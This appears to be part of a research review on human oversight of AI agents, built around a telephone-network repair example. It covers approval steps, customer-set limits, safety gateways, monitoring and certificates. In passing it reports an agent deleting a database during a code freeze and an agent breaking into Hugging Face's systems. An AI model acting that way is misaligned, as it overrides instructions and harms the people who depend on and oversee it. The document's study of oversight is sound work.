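The drone experiment described earlier also tested whether limiting people's choices helps them supervise. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* that people made clearly better decisions only when the AI blocked five of the six possible actions and left only the right one. Blocking two or four actions did not clearly help. Because the one action left was the right one, the experiment cannot show whether people would have noticed a wrong recommendation.

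Restricting people to one action also made them feel less in control and find the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over the ten rounds. Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more in control made better decisions. Feeling in control may have helped them concentrate, or they may have felt in control because they were doing well. In related work, Faas and colleagues warn that a bored or distracted overseer will struggle to keep track of the situation. An engineer who approves the only available option every night may be in a similar position, but no participant did the task for longer than an afternoon.

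### When people improve the result

Research on lending gives the best evidence that human reviewers can correct an AI system in practice. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on how people and an algorithm evaluate loans together. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. In some cases, disagreeing with the AI led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers.

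Reviewers also need a basis for disagreeing. In an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, described in *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. The combination made them rethink their decisions and notice connections in the data that they had missed. In Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment, by contrast, people had only the same facts as the model, and their changes made its estimates slightly less accurate.

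But people do not always want information that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could have revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these gave them new information that would have made their decisions more accurate.

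A company could create the same problem on its network by rewarding the on-call engineer only for restoring service quickly. The engineer would then have a reason not to open evidence that might force them to reject the agent's plan. A detailed explanation will achieve little unless the company also gives people time to read it and does not penalise them for a justified delay.

Lending suits human review better than network repair does. A loan officer can usually take longer over a decision without making it worse, and a bad loan rarely causes the next one to fail. The lending results are therefore more relevant to planned work, such as a scheduled configuration change, than to emergency repairs.

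Another promising approach is to give people and AI different parts of the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory, and other features of those experiments may explain the better results. At the telephone company, the agent could find the fault and prepare the repair while an engineer decided which customers should get service back first. The engineer would then contribute their own judgement instead of repeating the agent's work in less time.

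### When an approval rule protects a flawed system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that an approval step that catches few errors can do damage by making people accept a system they should have refused. Green examined 41 policy documents on government use of algorithms, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. The policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, but most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to front-line staff, who then become the moral crumple zone.

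Suppose the telephone company's board would refuse to let an agent change the core routers alone, but agrees once an engineer has to approve each change. If the engineer catches 14 percent of the dangerous changes, the board has accepted 86 percent of the risk it meant to refuse. The board would have been better off without the approval rule, because it would then have rejected the agent or demanded stronger protection.

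Green's argument applies less directly to networks in some respects. The policies mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family. Such decisions are often hard to evaluate, while an engineer can usually see within minutes whether calls are going through again. Companies can also redesign an approval step that does not work, so poor results from existing systems do not prove that all human oversight must fail.

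Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the agency's case before it could go ahead. Green does not recommend banning algorithms or leaving them to act alone.

Companies could adopt the requirement for evidence without waiting for a law. They could occasionally send engineers dangerous requests that cannot run, as in Anthropic's experiment, and count how many the engineers reject. They should also include good repairs, because otherwise an engineer who rejects everything would pass. If the engineers approve most of the dangerous requests, the company should not count their approval as protection when it decides what the agent may do.

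### Approving the 2 a.m. repair

Whether the engineer should approve the 2 a.m. repair depends on how much damage a mistake could do and how many mistakes the engineer would catch. We use the same invented figures as before. A good repair takes the agent one minute and the engineer forty. A wrong change causes 840 minutes of outage, or the equivalent of 16,800 if it brings down the national network. We also assume that the agent is wrong once in 100 repairs and that the engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up and review its plan.

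The table shows the expected loss, in minutes of outage for the region's users. It leaves out the engineer's own mistakes, good plans that the engineer rejects, and the small amount of extra time that manual repairs take after a rejection.

| Who decides | A mistake affects only the region | A mistake brings down the national network |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | 9 | 169 |
| The engineer approves and catches 13.6% of mistakes | 23 | 161 |
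| The engineer approves and catches 50% of mistakes | 20 | 100 |
| The engineer approves and catches 90% of mistakes | 17 | 33 |
| The engineer makes the repair | 40 | 40 |

For the regional repair, waking the engineer makes the expected outage longer, because even an engineer who caught every mistake would save 8.4 minutes on average but take 15 minutes to do it. For a change that could bring down the national network, requiring the engineer's approval is better than letting the agent act alone. It is also better than having the engineer make the repair, but only if the engineer catches at least six out of seven mistakes.

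To catch that many, the engineer needs enough time to check the plan. During an outage, the company could let the agent first send traffic along a backup route that engineers have already tested, so that customers have some service while the engineer reviews the permanent repair. Without this stopgap, every minute of checking prolongs the outage and increases the pressure to approve the repair.

The engineer also needs information from sources other than the agent's summary. They should be able to see the exact line the agent wants to change, the company's list of that evening's changes, and readings from a separate monitoring system. They also need to know how to reverse the repair if the network fails and they can't reach the router remotely, as happened at Rogers.

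To make sense of this information, the engineer must have repaired similar faults by hand recently enough to recognise a bad plan. They also need the authority to reject it. If they have to justify every rejection to a manager but never an approval, approving will be safer for their career. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends giving the people who oversee AI clear goals and responsibilities. It treats human oversight as one layer in a wider risk management system because oversight cannot address every risk.

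Finally, the engineer should see only the few requests that matter. If 20 of the agent's 1,000 daily actions could affect the core network, spending 15 minutes on each takes five hours, which fits into one shift. Reviewing all 1,000 for two minutes each takes about 33 hours and gives the dangerous ones far less attention. But someone has to identify those 20 actions reliably, and the company should not leave this to the agent, because an agent that is wrong about a repair may also be wrong about its risk.

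## Do limits set by the customer, and widened in steps, reduce distrust?

A customer can decide in advance what an agent may do, instead of judging each action. In forecasting experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they had even slight control over it. Several companies have also let AI run their cooling equipment after first using it only to give advice or to act within narrow limits. But very little direct evidence shows whether customers trust an agent more when they write its limits themselves. The safety argument for limits is stronger, because a company needs less evidence before relying on an agent whose mistakes can do only limited damage.

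### How much control people need

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would use an imperfect forecasting model if they could change its answers. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 high school students had ranked in a mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

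One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, with no changes allowed, and 32 percent chose the model. Another group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 percent chose the model. The researchers then ran a similar experiment online, in which people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Another experiment varied how far people could adjust the forecasts about students.

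| Participants and task | Chose the model when they could not change it | When they could adjust every forecast slightly | When they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 in a laboratory, students | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 1,040 online, airline passengers | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 816 online, students | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles), 71% (5), 68% (2) | Not tested |

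Cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. People used only part of the range they were allowed, moving forecasts by an average of 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2.

These gains (21 to 44 percentage points) are much larger than the 7 points that Sele and Chugunova found in a similar task. One likely reason is that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could choose to do the whole task themselves, as an engineer offered an agent often can.

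Participants who could adjust the student forecasts also made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model. In the airline task, however, people who could replace ten forecasts did no better than people who could not change any, partly because some made large, harmful changes. Limiting the size of each change worked more reliably than limiting the number of changes. This might not hold for engineers, who often know things an agent does not. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply chain companies in which experts improved an algorithm's forecasts with large corrections but not with small ones.

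### Real control or a token of it

The option to adjust the model's result by two percentiles raised the share of people who chose the model from 47 to 68 percent, even though it gave them almost no power over the result. Perfect adjustments could have cut the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles, and a participant with an average error would have earned the same 20-cent bonus with or without them.

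Dietvorst and colleagues think people may dislike algorithms partly because they cannot step in when they suspect a mistake. But a change of two percentiles barely corrects a forecast that is wrong by 30, so in this task even a small amount of control seems to have been enough to persuade people to use the algorithm. The researchers did not test adjustments smaller than two percentiles, and the effect may disappear at some point below that.

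The token control led people to a sensible choice because the model was more accurate than they were. It would probably also make a bad algorithm more attractive, although the experiments did not include one. If a vendor let the telephone company's engineers delay any of the agent's repairs by up to 30 seconds, the engineers might feel better about the agent, but the delay would not reduce the damage from a wrong repair.

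In a fourth experiment, researchers assigned 818 people a method for making ten forecasts, then told them how accurate the forecasts had been. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied with their method and less confident in it. People who could adjust the forecasts did not, even though their results were no better.

Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of the people who had been able to adjust the model, 30 percent chose to use it without changes, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Keeping the ability to adjust was still the most popular choice in every group.

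This is the closest experimental support for giving an agent more freedom in steps, because people who started with some control were more willing to give it up. But evidence of errors also affected them less, so control may prevent a loss of trust in an agent whether or not that loss is deserved.

Involving people in how a model is built may do less to change their behaviour. Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, asked 216 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won at home. Participants whose answer differed from an AI model's saw the model's answer and could switch to it. Half the participants first chose who should select the facts the model would use. They picked an expert working with an algorithm in 48 percent of choices, an expert alone in 32 percent and an algorithm alone in 20 percent.

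These preferences had no clear effect on what people did. Participants switched to the model's answer about 45 percent of the time, and neither the selection method nor the chance to choose it made a significant difference. The model used the same facts in every case, so its advice was equally good. Only about 36 people were assigned to each method in the other half of the sample, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

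Kornowicz and Thommes contrast their result with an earlier finding by Cheng and Chouldechova that people became less averse to an algorithm when they could choose how it was trained or adjust its output, but not when they could change its inputs. If the same holds for agents, asking engineers which logs an agent should read will reduce their distrust less than letting them restrict what it does.

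### Limits a company can set

A company can restrict an agent in several ways. The examples below are invented, but each type of limit could apply to the telephone company's 2 a.m. repair.

| Type of limit | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | The agent may restart routers and restore saved configurations, and nothing else | A permitted action at the wrong moment |
| Quantity or spending | It may change at most five routers a night and spend at most $500 on extra capacity | A single change with wide effects |
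| Protected systems | It may not change core routers or emergency call equipment | Damage that spreads from an unprotected system |
| Hours | It may make planned changes only between 1 and 5 a.m. | A bad change whose effects appear when traffic rises in the morning |
| Approval threshold | It must ask an engineer if more than 10,000 customers could lose service | A wrong estimate of how many customers are at risk |
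| Rollback | The system restores the old configuration if fewer calls connect after a change | Actions that nobody can undo, or a failure that cuts off access |

The Rogers outage shows why a company needs more than one type of limit. Deleting a single filter brought down the network, so a cap of five routers a night might not have prevented the outage, but a rule protecting routing filters would have. A company can check whether its limits are meaningful by asking which past outages they would have prevented, including those caused by its own staff.

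The limits must also work even if the agent ignores or misreads them. Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze because the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. A separate program that refuses forbidden commands does not depend on how the agent interprets its instructions. The company must also make sure the agent has no other route to the equipment and cannot edit the limits.

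Equinix, which operates data centres around the world, uses a separate program of this kind, called a "gateway". In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez (2026) describes how a machine-learning model proposes small changes to air temperature and humidity, and the gateway checks each one before it reaches the local equipment. The gateway blocks any change that would take the data centre outside its safe range, and sends feedback to the model so that it proposes fewer unsafe changes. The gateway protects only against dangers that the safe range covers.

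A company can also start with tighter limits than it needs. *AI controls support AI demand surge*, a blog post by Phaidra, which sells AI control for cooling, is written as a data centre operator's log and may be illustrative. The operator plans to "overconstrain" the AI for the first few months, keeping its settings well inside the limits promised to the data centre's tenant. If the contract allowed air of up to 27°C, for example, the operator might stop the AI at 24°C. A two-degree mistake would then break the operator's own rule but not the contract.

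### From advice to control at Google

Google went through a similar process in its data centres over several years. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Engineers had trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict a data centre's energy efficiency. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. In a test on a live data centre, following the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

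People still had to carry out the recommendations by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators said this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards combinations whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then checks the best of the rest against the operators' list of safety limits. It sends the settings that pass from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before changing anything.

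The second check protects the data centre if the cloud software has a fault or the instructions are corrupted on the way. It helps less if the same engineers left the same danger off both lists.

Google's system has other protections in case something goes wrong after a change. It monitors the cooling continuously and switches automatically to a neutral state if the AI breaks a safety limit. Operators also have real control, because they can switch the AI off at any time and the ordinary rule-based controls smoothly take over the cooling.

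Efficiency was about 12 percent better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30 percent better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, and the number of training examples grew several times over in that period. They had kept the AI within narrow limits, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen those limits later. So the rise from 12 to 30 percent is evidence that the AI improved, but not that widening its limits was safe or profitable. The 40 percent figure from 2016 came from a different comparison and does not measure how much the limits reduced savings.

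The case is also limited evidence about distrust, because Gamble and Gao did not measure trust and give no figures for how often operators switched the AI off. The operators had used the AI's advice for some time before they asked for automation, and they presumably would not have asked if they had found the advice dangerous, but they also wanted less work.

More importantly, DeepMind, which helped to build the system, has the same parent company as Google, the customer. If the AI had damaged a data centre, there would have been no outside vendor to dispute the bill with. Google could also examine and change the software, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

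### Cooling systems at outside customers

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, which supplies building controls, to try a similar system on buildings that Google did not own. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month tests at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The AI and Trane's existing controls ran on alternate days so that both faced similar weather and demand. The AI used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting deployment.

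The experiments show more clearly how hard it is for a customer to write limits. The building managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in a form a computer could use. The final list had 83 limits, 59 on the AI's actions and 24 on the results, such as water temperatures.

A control system can guarantee a limit on actions. If the AI may not set a chiller below a certain temperature, the software rejects any lower setting. A limit on results depends on a prediction, because the software has to estimate the water temperature after the change. Similarly, the telephone company could guarantee "change at most five routers", but "never cut off more than 10,000 customers" would depend on a prediction.

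Luo and colleagues trained several neural networks to make each prediction, to allow for errors. If the average prediction is *μ*, the standard deviation among the networks is *σ* and the limit is *u*, the system allows an action only if *μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*. A higher *α* makes it more cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water must stay at or below 8°C, the average prediction is 7.6°C and the standard deviation is 0.3°C. If *α* is 1, the total is 7.9°C and the system allows the action. If *α* is 2, the total is 8.2°C and it does not. The margin *ασ* helps when the networks' predictions differ, but networks trained on the same data can all make similar wrong predictions.

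The limits caused problems. Some combinations left the AI with no permitted action, and the engineers had to work out with the building managers which limits were really necessary. Other limits were so tight that Trane's existing controls broke them too. The AI stayed within the limits on results about as often as the existing controls did. The researchers call writing limits error-prone, even though they had specialists from three companies to help. A customer with a small IT team may need to start with a much shorter list of permitted actions.

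The American drug company Merck also tried an AI's advice before letting it control the cooling at one of its sites. *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024), by the AI's vendor, Phaidra, describes the work at this Pennsylvania site, which makes vaccines and other medicines. For a month in 2021, the AI sent recommendations for one of the site's four cooling plants, and staff decided which to carry out. They told Phaidra which ones they didn't follow so it could improve the AI. Energy use fell by 16.2 percent, and Merck approved autonomous control of all four plants.

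By the end of 2022, the AI was running each plant 84 percent of the time on average. Operators could take over whenever they wanted, for example to change equipment. Energy use fell again, but by less than in the trial. Phaidra and Merck concluded that the four plants were connected and that the AI in each did not account for the others, so Phaidra added a fifth AI to coordinate them.

The results may also differ because the trial measured the AI's recommendations after staff had filtered them. If staff removed the bad ones, the trial overstated how well the AI would do alone. A company that first uses an agent only for advice should therefore count the recommendations its staff reject for good reason as failures, because nobody will be there to stop them once the agent acts alone.

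Other companies have reported savings too:

- At the headquarters of Merck KGaA, a separate German company, autonomous control of the cooling cut its electricity use by 21 percent in three months, according to PharmTech's *Merck KGaA Reduced Cooling Energy by 21% Through AI Use* (2026).
- At Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre, a similar system cut costs by 11 to 15 percent, as Talib (2025), in *The intelligent loop*, reports for the Uptime Institute.
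- Equinix saves 900 megawatt-hours a year at one site in Frankfurt and was still evaluating a wider rollout in May 2026.

These cases show that outside customers will let AI directly control important equipment, at least when they can take back control. They do not show how many customers refused or gave up, since vendors and operators rarely publicise failed projects. Nor do they show that customers accepted AI control because of the limits, as the customers also had good results, lower bills and a backup system.

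No published experiment seems to have tested whether companies trust an agent more when they write its limits themselves than when the vendor writes identical ones. There also seems to be no experiment comparing companies that widened an agent's limits in steps with companies that gave it full freedom from the start. Cisco reports that network professionals name policy limits, override mechanisms and tamper-proof records among their conditions for trusting AI. That is evidence of what they want, but not of how they would behave after getting it.

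Cooling is also an easier case than most. Luo and colleagues' system chose values for 12 settings, so engineers could set a range for each. An agent built on a language model can write almost any command. Talib noted in 2025 that operators were not using language models to optimise chilled water systems. A building also warms up gradually, which gives the backup controls time to take over, while a bad routing change can spread across a network in seconds.

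### Learning where an agent can be trusted

Operators can also come to trust a system by working with it, and they often learn to trust it in some situations more than others. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed air traffic controllers in two British operations rooms and talked to 12 of them about their tools, including software that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool showed were not real, and that the skill was in recognising the real ones. Another found a tool right about 90 percent of the time and had learned to be careful in situations where it had been wrong before.

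Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge a map of "trust contours". The controllers knew where a tool was weak, told one another and worked around the problem, rather than trusting or distrusting the tool as a whole. An imperfect tool was therefore still useful to them. This supports giving an agent freedom for one type of task at a time. It also suggests that the engineers who work with an agent every night should help decide which task comes next, since they learn where it fails.

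However, the controllers could learn about false alarms because they saw so many. An engineer could work beside a network agent for years without seeing the one error that would bring down the network. The tools in the study also only gave warnings and did not direct aircraft. An agent that fixes faults unsupervised gives its operators fewer chances to notice its weak spots, and a new version of its model may have different weak spots.

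Practitioners in other industries describe a similar progression. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, in fields including telecommunications, defence, cars and banking. Most organisations still had people check the AI's output before acting on it, and many expected that people would later only monitor it. An engineering consultant who worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted people in the loop at first, and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

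The same consultant described what happened when engineers gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating its tests. In its next trial, in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and set off its emergency stop. That limit still worked even though the engineers' judgement had failed. The consultant concluded only that the engineers should have tested the new version first, not that the vehicle should have had less autonomy.

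Bosch and colleagues propose that an AI system's authority should match the quality of the tests, data, containment and human oversight around it. A system with too much authority is dangerous, and if it has too little, the company pays for protection it doesn't need. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. They found no single route that every organisation should follow, because organisations establish trust differently. Some measure results in use, some test in stages, some accept a known error rate and watch for changes, and others build the surrounding system so that the AI can do little harm.

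Experiments confirm that seeing results can raise trust. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, asked 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another to predict whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. After making each prediction, participants saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some learned what each couple had decided before moving on to the next. Some also saw an explanation of the AI's predictions.

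The researchers measured trust by how far people moved their predictions towards the AI's. For example, someone who moved from 40 to 60 percent after seeing the AI's prediction of 80 percent scored 0.5, because they had moved half the way. Learning the outcomes raised the score by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had a smaller, unreliable effect. Participants' accuracy improved only modestly.

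This seems to conflict with the 2015 experiments, in which people who saw an algorithm's errors became less willing to use it. That may be because Ahn and colleagues' participants could decide each time how far to follow the AI, while the earlier participants had to accept or reject the algorithm for the whole task. Dietvorst and colleagues' fourth experiment is consistent with this explanation, since people who could adjust the forecasts lost less confidence after seeing the results. A company may therefore get engineers to judge an agent more fairly by showing them the agent's results while they still have some control.

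But people in these experiments changed their behaviour after only ten outcomes. From ten outcomes, people can spot an AI that is wrong half the time, but they would almost certainly miss one that fails once in a thousand actions.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each action and its failures are independent, its chance of completing *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with a 1 percent chance of failing on each action would therefore still have about a 4.9 percent chance of a clean record after 300 actions.

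After 300 actions without a failure, a company can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The upper limit after *n* failure-free actions is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

An agent that acts more often builds such a record faster. Luo and colleagues' cooling system made a decision every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The table compares it with a network agent that makes one repair a night.

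| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free actions needed | Cooling system | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3½ months | 82 years |

The figures for cooling are too optimistic, because decisions made five minutes apart are far from independent. If the weather is mild at 2:00, it will be mild at 2:05, and even a hundred mild days don't show how the system would handle a heatwave. Luo and colleagues found that their system saved less energy when it was hot and demand was high. They also report that building managers expected a new system to match the old controls within a few weeks, which may be enough time to judge the energy bill but not the risk of a rare breakdown.

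For the most dangerous systems, a record of use cannot be enough by itself. One of Bosch and colleagues' interviewees designs driver assistance systems with a target of one failure in 100 million hours. To demonstrate that rate, a company would need 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 cars running day and night for a year.

A single failure also raises the number of actions needed. The upper limit becomes about 4.7/*n*, so the company needs about 47,000 actions instead of 30,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. It cannot restart the count after the failure unless it has changed the agent enough to treat it as a new one, and then it cannot count the earlier successes either.

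Limits on damage make this problem much easier, because a company does not need to rule out rare failures whose damage it can tolerate. In the 2 a.m. example, if the damage stays in one region, the agent is worth using as long as it fails in fewer than about 4.6 percent of repairs. By the rule of three, about 65 repairs without a failure are enough to show this, which takes about two months at one repair a night. If a mistake could bring down the national network, the failure rate must be below about 0.23 percent, and the company would need about 1,300 repairs without a failure, which takes about three and a half years.

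A reliable limit that confines the agent to one region therefore does as much for the company as three extra years of experience. The company can use the same reasoning to decide roughly how fast to give the agent more freedom. If the next step doubles the damage a mistake could do, the company needs about twice as many clean repairs first, or 130 in this example.

The earlier repairs count towards that number only if the agent would fail in the same ways and as often after the change. An agent's record of restarting routers is poor evidence of how well it would rewrite routing rules. Even the same task can change at a larger scale, as Merck and Phaidra found when they went from one cooling plant to four connected ones.

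## Do independent monitors, audits and certificates help?

A telephone company that watches its agent make one repair a night needs years to find out whether the agent fails once in a thousand repairs. An outside tester could simulate thousands of repairs in far less time, and could pick the ones most likely to go wrong. Most people say independent checks would make them trust AI more. Experiments with certificates have had mixed results, and they mainly measured what people said rather than what they did. Independent checks also make the agent safer mainly when they catch mistakes that the company's other checks miss.

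### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it sees | When it acts | Who usually pays | What its independence depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | The agent's commands and their effects | Before each action or soon after it | The customer | Who supplies it and which AI model it uses |
| Outside auditor or tester | Whatever the company under audit opens up, such as records or a test copy of the agent | Before purchase, after a major change or once a year | The company under audit, or its customer | Who chooses and pays the auditor |
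| Certificate or label | Only what the audit behind it covered | At purchase, until it expires | The vendor that applies for it | Who carries out the audit |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Through rules before use and investigations after an incident | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Whether it has its own experts or relies on the industry's |

Of the three, only monitoring software can stop a bad repair at 2 a.m. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) say the software should record the agent's goals, permissions and settings at the start, then log every tool the agent uses, every outside system it contacts and every time a person steps in.

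Cheng and colleagues propose a framework that combines fixed rules with checks by a language model. On the telephone network, a fixed rule could block any command that deletes a routing filter. A language model could check whether a series of permitted commands makes sense as a whole, which is hard to write as a rule. Cheng and colleagues have not tested this design, and one of them works for Inquiryon, an AI company.

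Good records also help after something goes wrong. DeBardeleben describes how Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the OpenAI agent that broke into its systems in July 2026. However, the agent had been at work for several days, so the records helped Hugging Face understand the intrusion but didn't prevent it.

An auditor can examine an agent much more thoroughly than monitoring software can, for example by attacking a test copy or interviewing the engineers who built the agent. But the audit describes the agent as it was at the time, and the vendor may replace the underlying model a few months later.

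A certificate reduces an audit to a yes or a no. One example is the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) used. Auditors check a digital product against 35 criteria in four areas: security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee of auditing experts then checks the auditors' report. The label is valid for three years, with two further audits in that time.

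"Reliability" here means things like keeping the service running, so the label does not show how often the AI is right. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 have a similar gap, because this international standard covers how an organisation manages its AI. A vendor could meet it and still sell an agent that often identifies the wrong router as faulty. The Responsible AI Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* calls for certificates that go beyond an organisation's management system, which will first require clear standards for the AI systems themselves.

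Regulators can demand information that a vendor would refuse to a customer, and can make every vendor follow the same rules. Regulation may also reassure people, since the senior officers in Lushenko's experiment trusted regulated military AI more than unregulated AI. However, a regulator can also make an agent unavailable at short notice. According to DeBardeleben, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, the company briefly suspended both for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. A telephone company that relied on one of those models would have needed its engineers to take over the model's work immediately.

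### What people say would reassure them

For *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked members of the public which assurances would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

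| Assurance | More willing to trust the AI |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train staff to use it responsibly | 84% |
| A human can correct, override or challenge it | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if it goes wrong | 82% |
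| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

Third-party assurance came last, which is notable because KPMG sells audits. The survey does not show why it ranked last. "Assured by an independent third party" is a vaguer promise than a right to opt out, and respondents may have wondered who the third party would be.

The other seven answers are so close together that ranking them means little. Respondents could agree to each assurance without giving anything up, so most people agreed to all of them. The survey is better evidence of a change over time. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who said such assurances would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72 to 80 percent by 2024, as people became more worried about the risks.

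Independent checks came first in a Gallup poll of Americans and last in KPMG's survey, though support was almost the same, at 72 and 74 percent. The rankings differ because the surveys compared independent checks with different alternatives. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that Gallup asked who should test the safety of AI systems before release. Independent experts were chosen by 72 percent, the government by 48 percent and the companies themselves by 37 percent. KPMG instead compared third-party assurance with human control, laws and staff training.

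Support is higher still for the most powerful systems. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 89 percent supported an independent review of these systems before deployment, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky one. Distrust of companies probably explains part of this support. Only 9 percent thought industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to protect the public. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent of adults had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

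People's beliefs about safeguards may have little to do with the safeguards that exist. In KPMG's statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was a combination of belief that current safeguards are adequate and confidence in the institutions that use AI. Yet 83 percent of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Some people may trust AI because they think the rules are good, but others probably already trust it and assume the rules are good.

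### What certificates do in experiments

Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 Swiss adults to rate their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then introduced the Digital Trust Label and asked participants to rate the same systems again with the label. For medical diagnosis, hiring and loans, where the stakes are high, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the AI from 53 to 61. For choosing music, planning routes and comparing prices, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76.

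The survey had no comparison group that gave two ratings without seeing a label. Participants had just read about the label, and many could have guessed that the researchers expected higher ratings the second time. The larger gain for high-stakes systems may also reflect their lower starting point. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey but took no part in the research.

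Three newer experiments, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), avoid the first problem by randomly assigning people to see the same AI system with or without a label. Across the three experiments, the label increased people's trust and their intention to use the AI. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a wider population.

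Other experiments found almost nothing:

- Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system. They did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.
- Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. A certificate from a reliable agency had practically no effect on their trust or on how much money they handed over.
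- *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) tested whether the label "trustworthy" changed people's belief that AI in cars does not take advantage of its users. The effect was small and could have been due to chance.

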